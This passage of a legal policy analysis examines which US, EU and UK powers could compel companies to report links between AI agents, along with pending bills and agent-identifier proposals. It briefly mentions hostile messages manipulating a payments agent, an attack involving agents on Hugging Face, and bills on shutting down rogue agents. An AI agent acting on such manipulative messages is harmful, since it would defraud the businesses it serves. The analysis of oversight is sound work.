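A company could argue that a permanent reporting system for AI agents across the economy is such a power. The government would reply that answering questions is far less disruptive than closing power stations. It could also cite *Morton Salt*, where the Court accepted that long-unused powers may deserve close scrutiny but held that agencies do not lose them through disuse. The government's reply is convincing for a few letters about critical systems, but less so for quarterly returns from every business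 with an AI agent, especially under a statute whose use for AI already depends on a disputed reading of "national defense".

### Clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act

A federal agency needs clearance before it puts identical questions to ten or more companies, and getting it can take about four months. The agency normally takes public comments for 60 days, then submits the survey to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which has up to 60 more days to decide. Clearance lasts at most three years. The government cannot penalise a company for failing to answer a survey that lacks a valid clearance number.

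An agency that surveys only nine companies may still need approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers surveys of ten or more persons. OMB's rules count everyone the agency approaches within 12 months, so letters to nine companies in January and nine others in June total 18. The rules also presume that a survey of all or most of an industry involves at least ten persons. If the FTC wrote to nine AI laboratories that made up nearly the whole industry, it might have to rebut that presumption. The Act exempts investigations of specific companies, but not general inquiries into an industry.

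A rushed federal survey of cryptocurrency miners led to a lawsuit in 2024. That January, the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, asked for emergency clearance to survey miners about their energy use. The budget office approved the request in two days, according to Texas Blockchain Council and Riot Platforms' *TBC v. DOE Verified Complaint* (2024). The survey covered 82 companies, according to Rowe's *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (2024).

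The agency estimated that its emergency survey would take 30 minutes to answer, but the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". It found that the agency's facts probably fell far short of justifying emergency clearance, and temporarily barred the agency from making the plaintiffs answer. The agency dropped the survey, agreed to destroy the data it had received and started again under the ordinary procedure, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*.

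If an agency sought emergency clearance after a failure that spread between AI agents, it would need evidence that waiting about four months would probably harm the public, and an honest estimate of how long companies would take to search their logs.

### Limits in the European Union

Under EU law, the main limits are that a request must be necessary for its stated purpose and proportionate to it; there is no ten-company threshold. The leading cases on these limits concern competition investigations, but the courts would probably apply similar principles to requests under Article 91 of the AI Act.

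In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision requiring a cement company to answer a very long questionnaire, because the Commission's reasons were too brief and vague to show what it suspected and why it needed so much information. In *Qualcomm v Commission* (2021), however, the Court upheld a demanding request despite the company's complaint about the work involved. The AI Office could therefore ask a laboratory for a large amount of data on agents' access to tools, provided it explained which duty it was checking and why it needed each kind of data.

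European companies also have a limited right not to incriminate themselves, which American corporations lack. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a company suspected of joining a plastics cartel objected to the Commission's questions. The Court held that a company must supply facts and documents, even if they help prove an infringement, but need not give answers that amount to admitting one. A regulator could therefore ask "Which outside agents did your model contact on 3 May?" but not "Why did you fail to control the risk from those contacts?"

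Professional secrecy limits what officials may do with the information companies report. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them to disclose confidential information about companies, expressly including their "business relations", a term that describes most links in an agent network. The AI Act and DORA add their own confidentiality rules. These rules can prevent publication and restrict sharing with other authorities, but none of them gives a company a general right to withhold information from the regulator.

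Commercial information also becomes less confidential with time. In *Baumeister* (2018), an investor requested documents that the German financial supervisor held on a failed firm. The Court of Justice ruled that not everything in a supervisor's file is confidential, and that commercial information normally stops being secret after five years. A map of AI agents would have little commercial value by then.

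### The same survey in four versions

Suppose an American agency writes a 20-question survey about a firm's AI agents and their connections. Nineteen questions ask for facts, such as the names of models, tool operators and companies whose agents interact with the firm's. The last asks how likely the firm's agents are to harm society. The agency promises to keep the answers confidential.

In the first two versions, the FTC sends the survey to software firms under section 6(b), which expressly covers a company's relations with other companies. In the other two, BIS sends it under section 705 and asks about every kind of agent, including those that buy office furniture, without connecting the questions to industrial capacity.

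| | Nine firms | Nine hundred firms |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statute (FTC) | Question 20 compels an opinion; some log requests may be too broad | The same objections, and the FTC needs clearance |
| Stretched statute (BIS) | The inquiry exceeds the statute; question 20 compels an opinion | The same objections, BIS needs clearance, and the scale makes a major questions argument more plausible |

The number of firms affects the procedure and the total burden, but does not by itself put a survey outside the statute. If each firm needs 40 hours to respond, a survey of nine firms takes 360 hours and a survey of 900 takes 36,000. An agency that told the budget office to expect 30 minutes per firm would have estimated only 450 hours for the larger survey.

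The government's best argument is that it cannot identify dangerous links until it has seen how agents connect. It is asking for facts that companies already hold, it will keep them confidential, and agencies have long collected similar reports on taxes, investments, chemicals and medical devices. These points should be enough to defend the first 19 questions in the FTC's version, once the agency has any clearance it needs, but it would be wise to drop the last question.

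A firm challenging BIS would do better to lead with the statute than with free speech. It could argue that BIS is using a power over defence production to build a general map of a new technology, which is a decision for Congress. This argument is strong and would probably defeat the survey of 900 firms. Even the survey of nine would be vulnerable unless BIS narrowed its subject. The firm might add that Congress would not need the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act it is considering if agencies already had such broad powers, but this point is weak because the bill concerns training data, not links between agents.

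The result would differ if the European Commission sent the same questions under Article 91. It could send them to nine model providers if it gave adequate reasons. The last question could even be one of the easiest to justify for models with systemic risk, because their providers must already assess those risks. But if most of the 900 firms only used other companies' models, Article 91 would not cover those firms.

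What an agency can do after losing depends on the objection.

| Successful objection | Effect on collection | What the agency can do next |
|---|---|---|
| The statute does not cover the subject or the firm | Bars it under that statute | Narrow the inquiry, use another power or ask the legislature for one |
| The survey lacks clearance | Bars penalties for not answering | Obtain clearance and send it again |
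| The demand is too broad, or an EU request lacks adequate reasons | Blocks that demand | Narrow it or explain it properly |
| The firm had no chance to object before a penalty | Blocks the inspection | Use a subpoena that a court can review |
| A question compels an opinion or, in the EU, an admission | Usually removes that question | Ask for the underlying facts |
| The answers contain business secrets | Usually none | Protect the answers and limit who sees them |

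## Which links in an agent network the law can reach, and where it stops

The table below applies each power to the six links between the bank, its suppliers and the company that sells it office equipment. It assumes that:

- every company has enough presence in the country concerned for that country's law to apply;
- the bank treats payments as a critical function;
- the authorities have designated the cloud provider as critical, but not the laboratory;
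- nothing has failed, and no authority suspects a breach.

"Reached" means an authority could identify the parties at both ends of the link without relying on a disputed reading of the law. "Arguably" means the answer depends on a disputed reading, or on facts the company may not have. The table shows what powers that take effect in 2027 will reach once they apply.

| Power | 1. Bank and software firm | 2. Software firm and laboratory | 3. Laboratory and cloud provider | 4. Payments agent and tool server | 5. Payments agent and supplier's agent | 6. Supplier's agent and open-weight model |
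|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Arguably: industry study | Arguably: industry study | Arguably: industry study | Arguably: industry study | Arguably: industry study | Arguably: "any person", but weak purpose |
| FTC Act, section 6(b) | Reached: software firm must answer | Reached: relations with other companies | Reached: relations with other companies | Reached: software firm must answer | Reached: equipment supplier must answer | Reached: equipment supplier must answer |
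| Commerce technology rules, 15 CFR part 791 | Not reached: no foreign adversary | Not reached: no foreign adversary | Not reached: no foreign adversary | Not reached: no foreign adversary | Not reached: no foreign adversary | Arguably: only a Chinese or Russian model, for example |
| Bank Service Company Act, section 7(c) | Reached: service for a bank | Arguably: "by contract or otherwise" | Arguably: "by contract or otherwise" | Arguably: examiners may read the agent's logs | Arguably: examiners may read the agent's logs | Not reached: no service for a bank |
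| Office of Financial Research, 12 U.S.C. 5344 | Arguably: financial stability purpose | Arguably: only what the bank knows | Arguably: only what the bank knows | Arguably: bank's logs | Arguably: bank's logs | Not reached: not a financial company |
| Incident laws, such as CIRCIA and SB 53 | Not reached: no incident | Not reached: no incident | Not reached: no incident | Not reached: no incident | Not reached: no incident | Not reached: no incident |
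| AI Act, Articles 13, 25(4) and 53(1)(b) | Not reached: agent not high-risk | Not reached: only the software firm gets the documents | Not reached: no duty to name the host | Not reached: agent not high-risk | Not reached: neither agent supplies the other | Not reached: no duty to report use |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Not reached: neither provides the model | Arguably: "necessary" to check compliance | Reached: Article 55 covers infrastructure | Arguably: only what the laboratory knows | Arguably: only what the laboratory knows | Not reached: supplier provides no model |
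| AI Act, Article 74 | Not reached: no compliance question | Not reached: no compliance question | Not reached: no compliance question | Not reached: no compliance question | Not reached: no compliance question | Not reached: no compliance question |
| DORA, Article 28(3) | Reached: ICT contract | Reached: critical function | Reached: critical function | Arguably: "ongoing basis" | Arguably: information for "effective supervision" | Not reached: not a financial firm |
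| DORA, Article 37, and UK section 312P | Not reached: no designation | Not reached: no designation | Reached: designated cloud provider | Not reached: no designation | Not reached: no designation | Not reached: no designation |
| UK register, from March 2027 | Reached: material arrangement | Reached: supply chain ranking | Reached: supply chain ranking | Arguably: market data can be material | Not reached: office supplies | Not reached: not a financial firm |

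Several powers clearly reach links 1, 2 and 3. Only section 6(b) of the FTC Act clearly reaches links 4, 5 and 6, because it applies to ordinary companies and covers their business in general. But the FTC would have to know that the equipment supplier exists before sending it an order, and its answer would cover only a single period. If the supplier traded only in Europe, the FTC probably could not compel it to answer, and no European power in the table clearly reaches links 4, 5 or 6.

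The European Commission can ask about link 3 because Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the physical infrastructure of those models. The Commission could hardly check compliance without asking whose computers the laboratory uses. If a national authority suspected a relevant breach, the row for Article 74 would change, because the authority could then question the software firm about its supply chain and the equipment supplier about its model.

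### A disputed case: link 5 under DORA

Link 5 falls outside the bank's register, so the supervisor would have to rely on its power under Article 28(3) to ask for information necessary for "effective supervision" of the bank. It is unclear how far those words extend.

The bank could argue that the words appear in an article about technology suppliers, next to the duty to hand over the register. On that reading, the supervisor could ask for details that explain the register, such as a copy of a contract, but not for a list of trading partners that use AI. Article 8(4) of DORA gives the bank some support, because it requires a firm to map the links among its own information and technology assets, and the equipment supplier's agent is not one of the bank's assets.

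The supervisor could answer that Article 28(3) refers to supervising the financial firm, which is broader than supervising its technology contracts. If a hostile message from the supplier's agent could make the payments agent pay a false invoice, the supervisor can't judge the bank's controls without knowing which outside agents can send such messages.

The supervisor has the better argument if it asks only for the names of companies whose agents negotiated with the payments agent last month and the sums they agreed. Its case for a permanent feed of every message would be weaker, because the feed would include prices and personal data that have little bearing on the bank's safety.

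The ECB may not need DORA for the largest euro area banks. Article 10 of Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013, which made the ECB a bank supervisor, lets it require all the information necessary for its supervisory tasks, including at regular intervals and in a set format. The ECB could therefore turn the narrow request into a monthly return without new legislation.

The bank would still be describing only its own side of the connection. It could name the equipment supplier, or perhaps only the web address that the payments agent contacted, but it might not know which model was at the other end.

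### A disputed case: link 6 under section 705

Suppose the equipment supplier is American, has 40 employees and runs its sales agent on a free model. Section 705 covers the company whatever its size or line of business, so the dispute would be over whether its choice of model belongs in an industry study.

One supplier's model hardly matters to national defence, so BIS would have to base its case on how many suppliers use the same one. If 3,000 small companies that sell to defence contractors all ran their sales agents on the same free model, one flaw could disrupt all their orders in the same week. BIS would have to get the data from the companies themselves, because the developer may not know who downloaded its model. BIS defines a supplier as any organisation that provides inputs, which could include the developer of a free model.

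The company could reply that it sells chairs to a bank. BIS might say that banks are critical infrastructure and that the supplier's agent could harm the bank's agent. But the same reasoning would cover anyone who sends a bank an email, and a court would probably want clearer authority from Congress before accepting that argument.

The company would therefore probably have to answer if BIS had picked it from a sample of firms that supply defence contractors, but it could probably refuse if BIS had chosen it only because its agent deals with a bank.

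### Seven gaps

The table points to seven gaps in existing law.

1. Duties attach to companies and models, and rarely to the connections between them. Under the AI Act, the bank and the equipment supplier might each have to describe their own agent, but neither has to file a record of link 5. Dodd-Frank's provisions on credit exposures and swaps do concern connections, but only financial ones.
2. Coverage often depends on a regulated company at one end. DORA, the UK register and the Bank Service Company Act all stop before link 6. They would also miss two furniture companies whose agents traded only with each other.
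3. Reports follow contracts. DORA's register would include a tool server that the bank had signed up for, but probably not one that the agent found while working.
4. Companies give each other information that no authority routinely receives. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act has this effect at link 2, where the laboratory's documents go to the software firm.
5. Thresholds count training and not use. The Commission's best grounds for asking about link 2 come from Article 55, which applies to the laboratory because it used so much computation to train its model. If the same banks switched to a smaller model, the Commission could lose those grounds even though the payments stayed the same. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also set their thresholds by training.
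6. A self-hosted open-weight model may have no supplier that knows who uses it. The AI Act does not require users to tell the developer, and DORA probably does not require a bank to record a free download.
7. Some powers are temporary, and others produce information only after an incident. Section 705 is the clearest example of the first problem, and CIRCIA and SB 53 are examples of the second.

These gaps overlap. A law that covered every agent in finance, with or without a contract, would still miss the equipment supplier's model. A law based on how widely companies use a model would require a way to count users the developer doesn't know about.

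### What a new law would have to specify

A reporting law would need to define a link, because the definition determines how many links a company must report. The attack on Hugging Face shows how widely that number can vary. The more than 1,200 OpenAI agents on the message board exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If the law counted each message and file, OpenAI would have had more than 70,000 links to report. If it counted pairs of agents, there could have been about 719,000. If it counted pairs of companies, there would have been only a few, including OpenAI and Hugging Face.

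A practical reporting unit would be a pair of companies, or a company and a published model, for one business function over one month. Each entry would include the name of the model or tool, the number of dealings and whether an agent could commit its owner to a payment. Even a ten-second connection would count if money moved through it.

The duty to report should fall mainly on the company that uses the agent in its business. The bank could report links 1, 4 and 5, and the equipment supplier could report links 5 and 6. The software firm and the laboratory would have to report links 2 and 3, because the bank may not know about them. If each company reported only the links it takes part in, the law would be easier to defend after the Ninth Circuit's November ruling on supply chain emissions. This would also let the authority compare the bank's and the supplier's accounts of link 5.

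A size threshold based on use would fit dependencies better than one based on training. Suppose companies had to report once their agents could pay out more than $100 million a year without human approval. A bank whose agent handled $3 billion a day would pass that total in under an hour, while an equipment supplier with annual sales of $20 million probably never would.

This threshold would exempt small companies but reopen the gap at link 6. If 5,000 suppliers of that size all used the same flawed model, the law would not cover companies with $100 billion in combined annual sales. The authority could instead survey a random sample of small companies. If 10% of them used one model, a sample of 400 would normally give an estimate within three percentage points of the true figure. The estimate would show whether a problem existed, though it would not identify every user.

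Legislators would also have to choose who receives the reports. A financial supervisor understands payments but usually has no authority over furniture companies, while a trade ministry can question most businesses but does not supervise banks. One body could collect the reports if the law named the other authorities that may see them. Section 705 is unclear about such sharing, and the AI Act restricts it.

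The permitted uses of the reports should include supervising companies, warning those that share a dependency and investigating failures. Companies might report more candidly if the authority could not use their reports as evidence to fine them. A supervisor that found forty banks relying on one model should still be able to ask them to arrange backups, so the law should not ban every regulatory use. Access would have to be tightly restricted, since a complete map of dependencies would show an attacker which tool server to break into first.

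### What the bills in Congress would require

The broadest recent federal proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), published by Representative Trahan's office. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft in June to gather comments before formally introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

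The draft's transparency duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had gross revenue above $50 million in the previous year. Some duties apply only if that revenue was above $500 million. Before releasing a new model, a developer would have to publish its intended uses and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. It would not have to list its customers or the tools they connect.

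Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The draft defines these more broadly than California's SB 53 does, because losing control of a model would count even if nobody was killed or injured, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. But the report would only have to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, so a developer could comply without naming any outside system.

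The draft sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Officials could not use what companies submit to a new Center for AI Standards and Innovation for its research and testing work as a basis for regulating the activity described. The center's director would receive the incident reports, but the section that creates the center would expire after three years. Congress would then have to extend the section or find another recipient for the reports.

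The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's narrower bill from July, draws on the June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would set requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments based on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Like the draft, it focuses on developers, so it would do little to reveal links 4, 5 and 6.

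The AI AGENT Act comes closer to a registry of agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). Tech Policy Press called the June discussion draft the first federal draft law to address the power of AI agents. The bill mainly aims to help consumers use agents of their choice on large online platforms.

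The June text, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Warner's office, would require anyone offering such an agent to register with the FTC before the agent used the access that the bill guarantees. The provider could register by attesting to its own compliance, and the FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The office's summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), describes "a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted, secure AI agents", but the draft would register providers rather than individual agents.

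The draft defines a provider to include someone who runs an agent on their own behalf, so the equipment supplier would probably have to register if it used its self-hosted agent to sell through a marketplace with more than 50 million American customers. None of the existing powers requires the supplier to identify itself without being asked. The draft does not require registrants to name the model, but the FTC could use its registry to decide whom to ask about link 6.

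Other parts of the draft would create records of links, but the FTC would not routinely receive those records. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express permission, and it would have to keep records of its actions for the user. Platforms would have to tell the FTC when they refused an agent access on security or privacy grounds, but not when they granted access.

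Neither the bank nor the software firm would have to register the payments agent unless it used a large consumer platform. The bill could therefore help with part of link 6 while leaving out most business agents. The text as introduced may differ from the June draft.

Several other proposals concern agents or disclosure, but none that is public would plainly require a record of links.

- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, seeks national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks (IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). The two had announced a bill on security standards for agents after the Hugging Face breach (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Companies that followed such standards might keep lists of their agents, which an authority with a separate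 power could request.
- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would require disclosures about training data and a model's purposes and limits, but it exempts open-source models (Bill Sponsor's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, 2026).
- A Senate measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).
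- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). This would give companies a reason to keep logs, but the logs might emerge only in court.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it would require outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, to assess the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the bill's risk thresholds. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus mentions agents but adds no duty to report on them.

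None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

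According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but the party has not decided how to handle AI legislation. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill could also face a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, with 259 seats, 31 House Republicans.

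### Identifiers and registries for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to make links visible while agents are working: identifiers that show which agents are involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. An identifier could come with details such as the underlying model and the company responsible. If the equipment supplier's agent presented one, the bank's logs could show who was at the other end of link 5 and which model the supplier used in link 6.

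A company that hosts its own agent could leave the identifier out. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that providers of computing, tools and other services could make access conditional on measures like these. The bank could likewise refuse to let its payments agent negotiate with an unidentified agent. The supplier would then have a commercial reason to identify its model, which would help with link 6, where the law does not.

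Later papers propose ways to identify agents and the people responsible for them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for each running instance, since two copies of one model may have different tools and instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends existing login standards so that an agent can prove who authorised it and within what limits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for tracing an agent's actions to a person or company and for reporting incidents.

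In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on applying identity standards to software and AI agents. Warner's June draft would direct NIST to identify or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration and for keeping auditable records of its actions.

A party to an interaction can use an identifier to check whom it is dealing with, and an authority can use a registry to see who exists. Even with both, a link is recorded only if someone saves the interaction. To combine the saved records, an authority would also need a common code for models and their versions, like the Legal Entity Identifier for companies.

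A registry of every agent instance would be hard to keep current, because a company can start 1,200 agents for one test and delete them the same day. It would be easier to register the companies that run agents, as Warner's draft does, and have each company keep its own records of instances.

Identifiers also carry risks. If every purchase or search by a person's agent carried a permanent code, companies and governments could follow that person from one website to the next. Chan, Ezell and colleagues discuss this loss of privacy and the power such systems could give whoever runs them. For reporting, the code could identify the company behind a business agent, and consumers' agents could stay out of the system.

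### The case against a new mandate

Opponents of a new mandate can point first to the hours it would take. If 20,000 companies each spent 40 hours a year on reports, the total would be 800,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 400 people. Large banks could easily handle this, but a small software firm might have to take an engineer off other work. The reports could also be poor. Most registers in DORA's 2024 trial failed at least one check, and those registers covered contracts, which are much easier to list than an agent's dealings.

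The forms could also be out of date before anyone used them. The Office of Financial Research received the first reports from dealers 23 months after it proposed its repo rule. On that timetable, a rule on AI agents proposed in January 2028 would produce its first data in December 2029. DORA's register already lacks a code for AI. A form designed for today's models and tool servers could develop similar gaps, though an agency could reduce the problem if Congress let it update the form without a new statute.

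A third objection is that authorities already have enough power and have barely used it for this purpose. Section 6(b) reaches every link in the network if the companies are American. The FTC is also willing to demand information from AI companies. Lau and colleagues report that in October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and later sought testimony from Anthropic executives. But the subpoenas were part of a consumer protection investigation, and the reported demands did not include a map of customers and tools.

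The European Commission could also use Article 17 of Regulation (EC) No 1/2003, which lets it investigate a whole sector of the economy if circumstances suggest that competition may be restricted or distorted. It can question any company in the sector and fine those that fail to answer a formal decision up to 1% of annual turnover. The Commission used this power for an inquiry into online commerce that began in 2015, gathering evidence from nearly 1,900 companies and examining about 8,000 contracts. A similar inquiry into AI agents, which the Commission has not yet opened, could reach links 2 to 6 if there were a genuine concern about competition, such as software firms being unable to leave their model supplier.

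Governments could also restrict dangerous connections instead of recording them. Lau and colleagues report that in October three American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents, including limits on the tools and networks agents can use. A bank that let its payments agent call only ten approved tools would have much less to report, and the limit would protect the bank even if no regulator read its report.

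These objections are strong against a general duty on every business with an agent, but weaker against a narrow duty on companies whose agents move large sums. Authorities can use existing powers to find out how a network looked in one month, but none has clear power to keep a current record of links 4, 5 and 6 across the economy. A sector inquiry requires a competition problem, and FTC studies are slow and backed by weak fines.

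Authorities could first run a trial under existing powers, as the Office of Financial Research did with its pilots before its repo rule. An FTC study of nine companies could show whether their logs identify the other party, how often they change models and how many hours they need to answer the questions. If the logs held only web addresses, Congress would know to require identifiers before it required reports.
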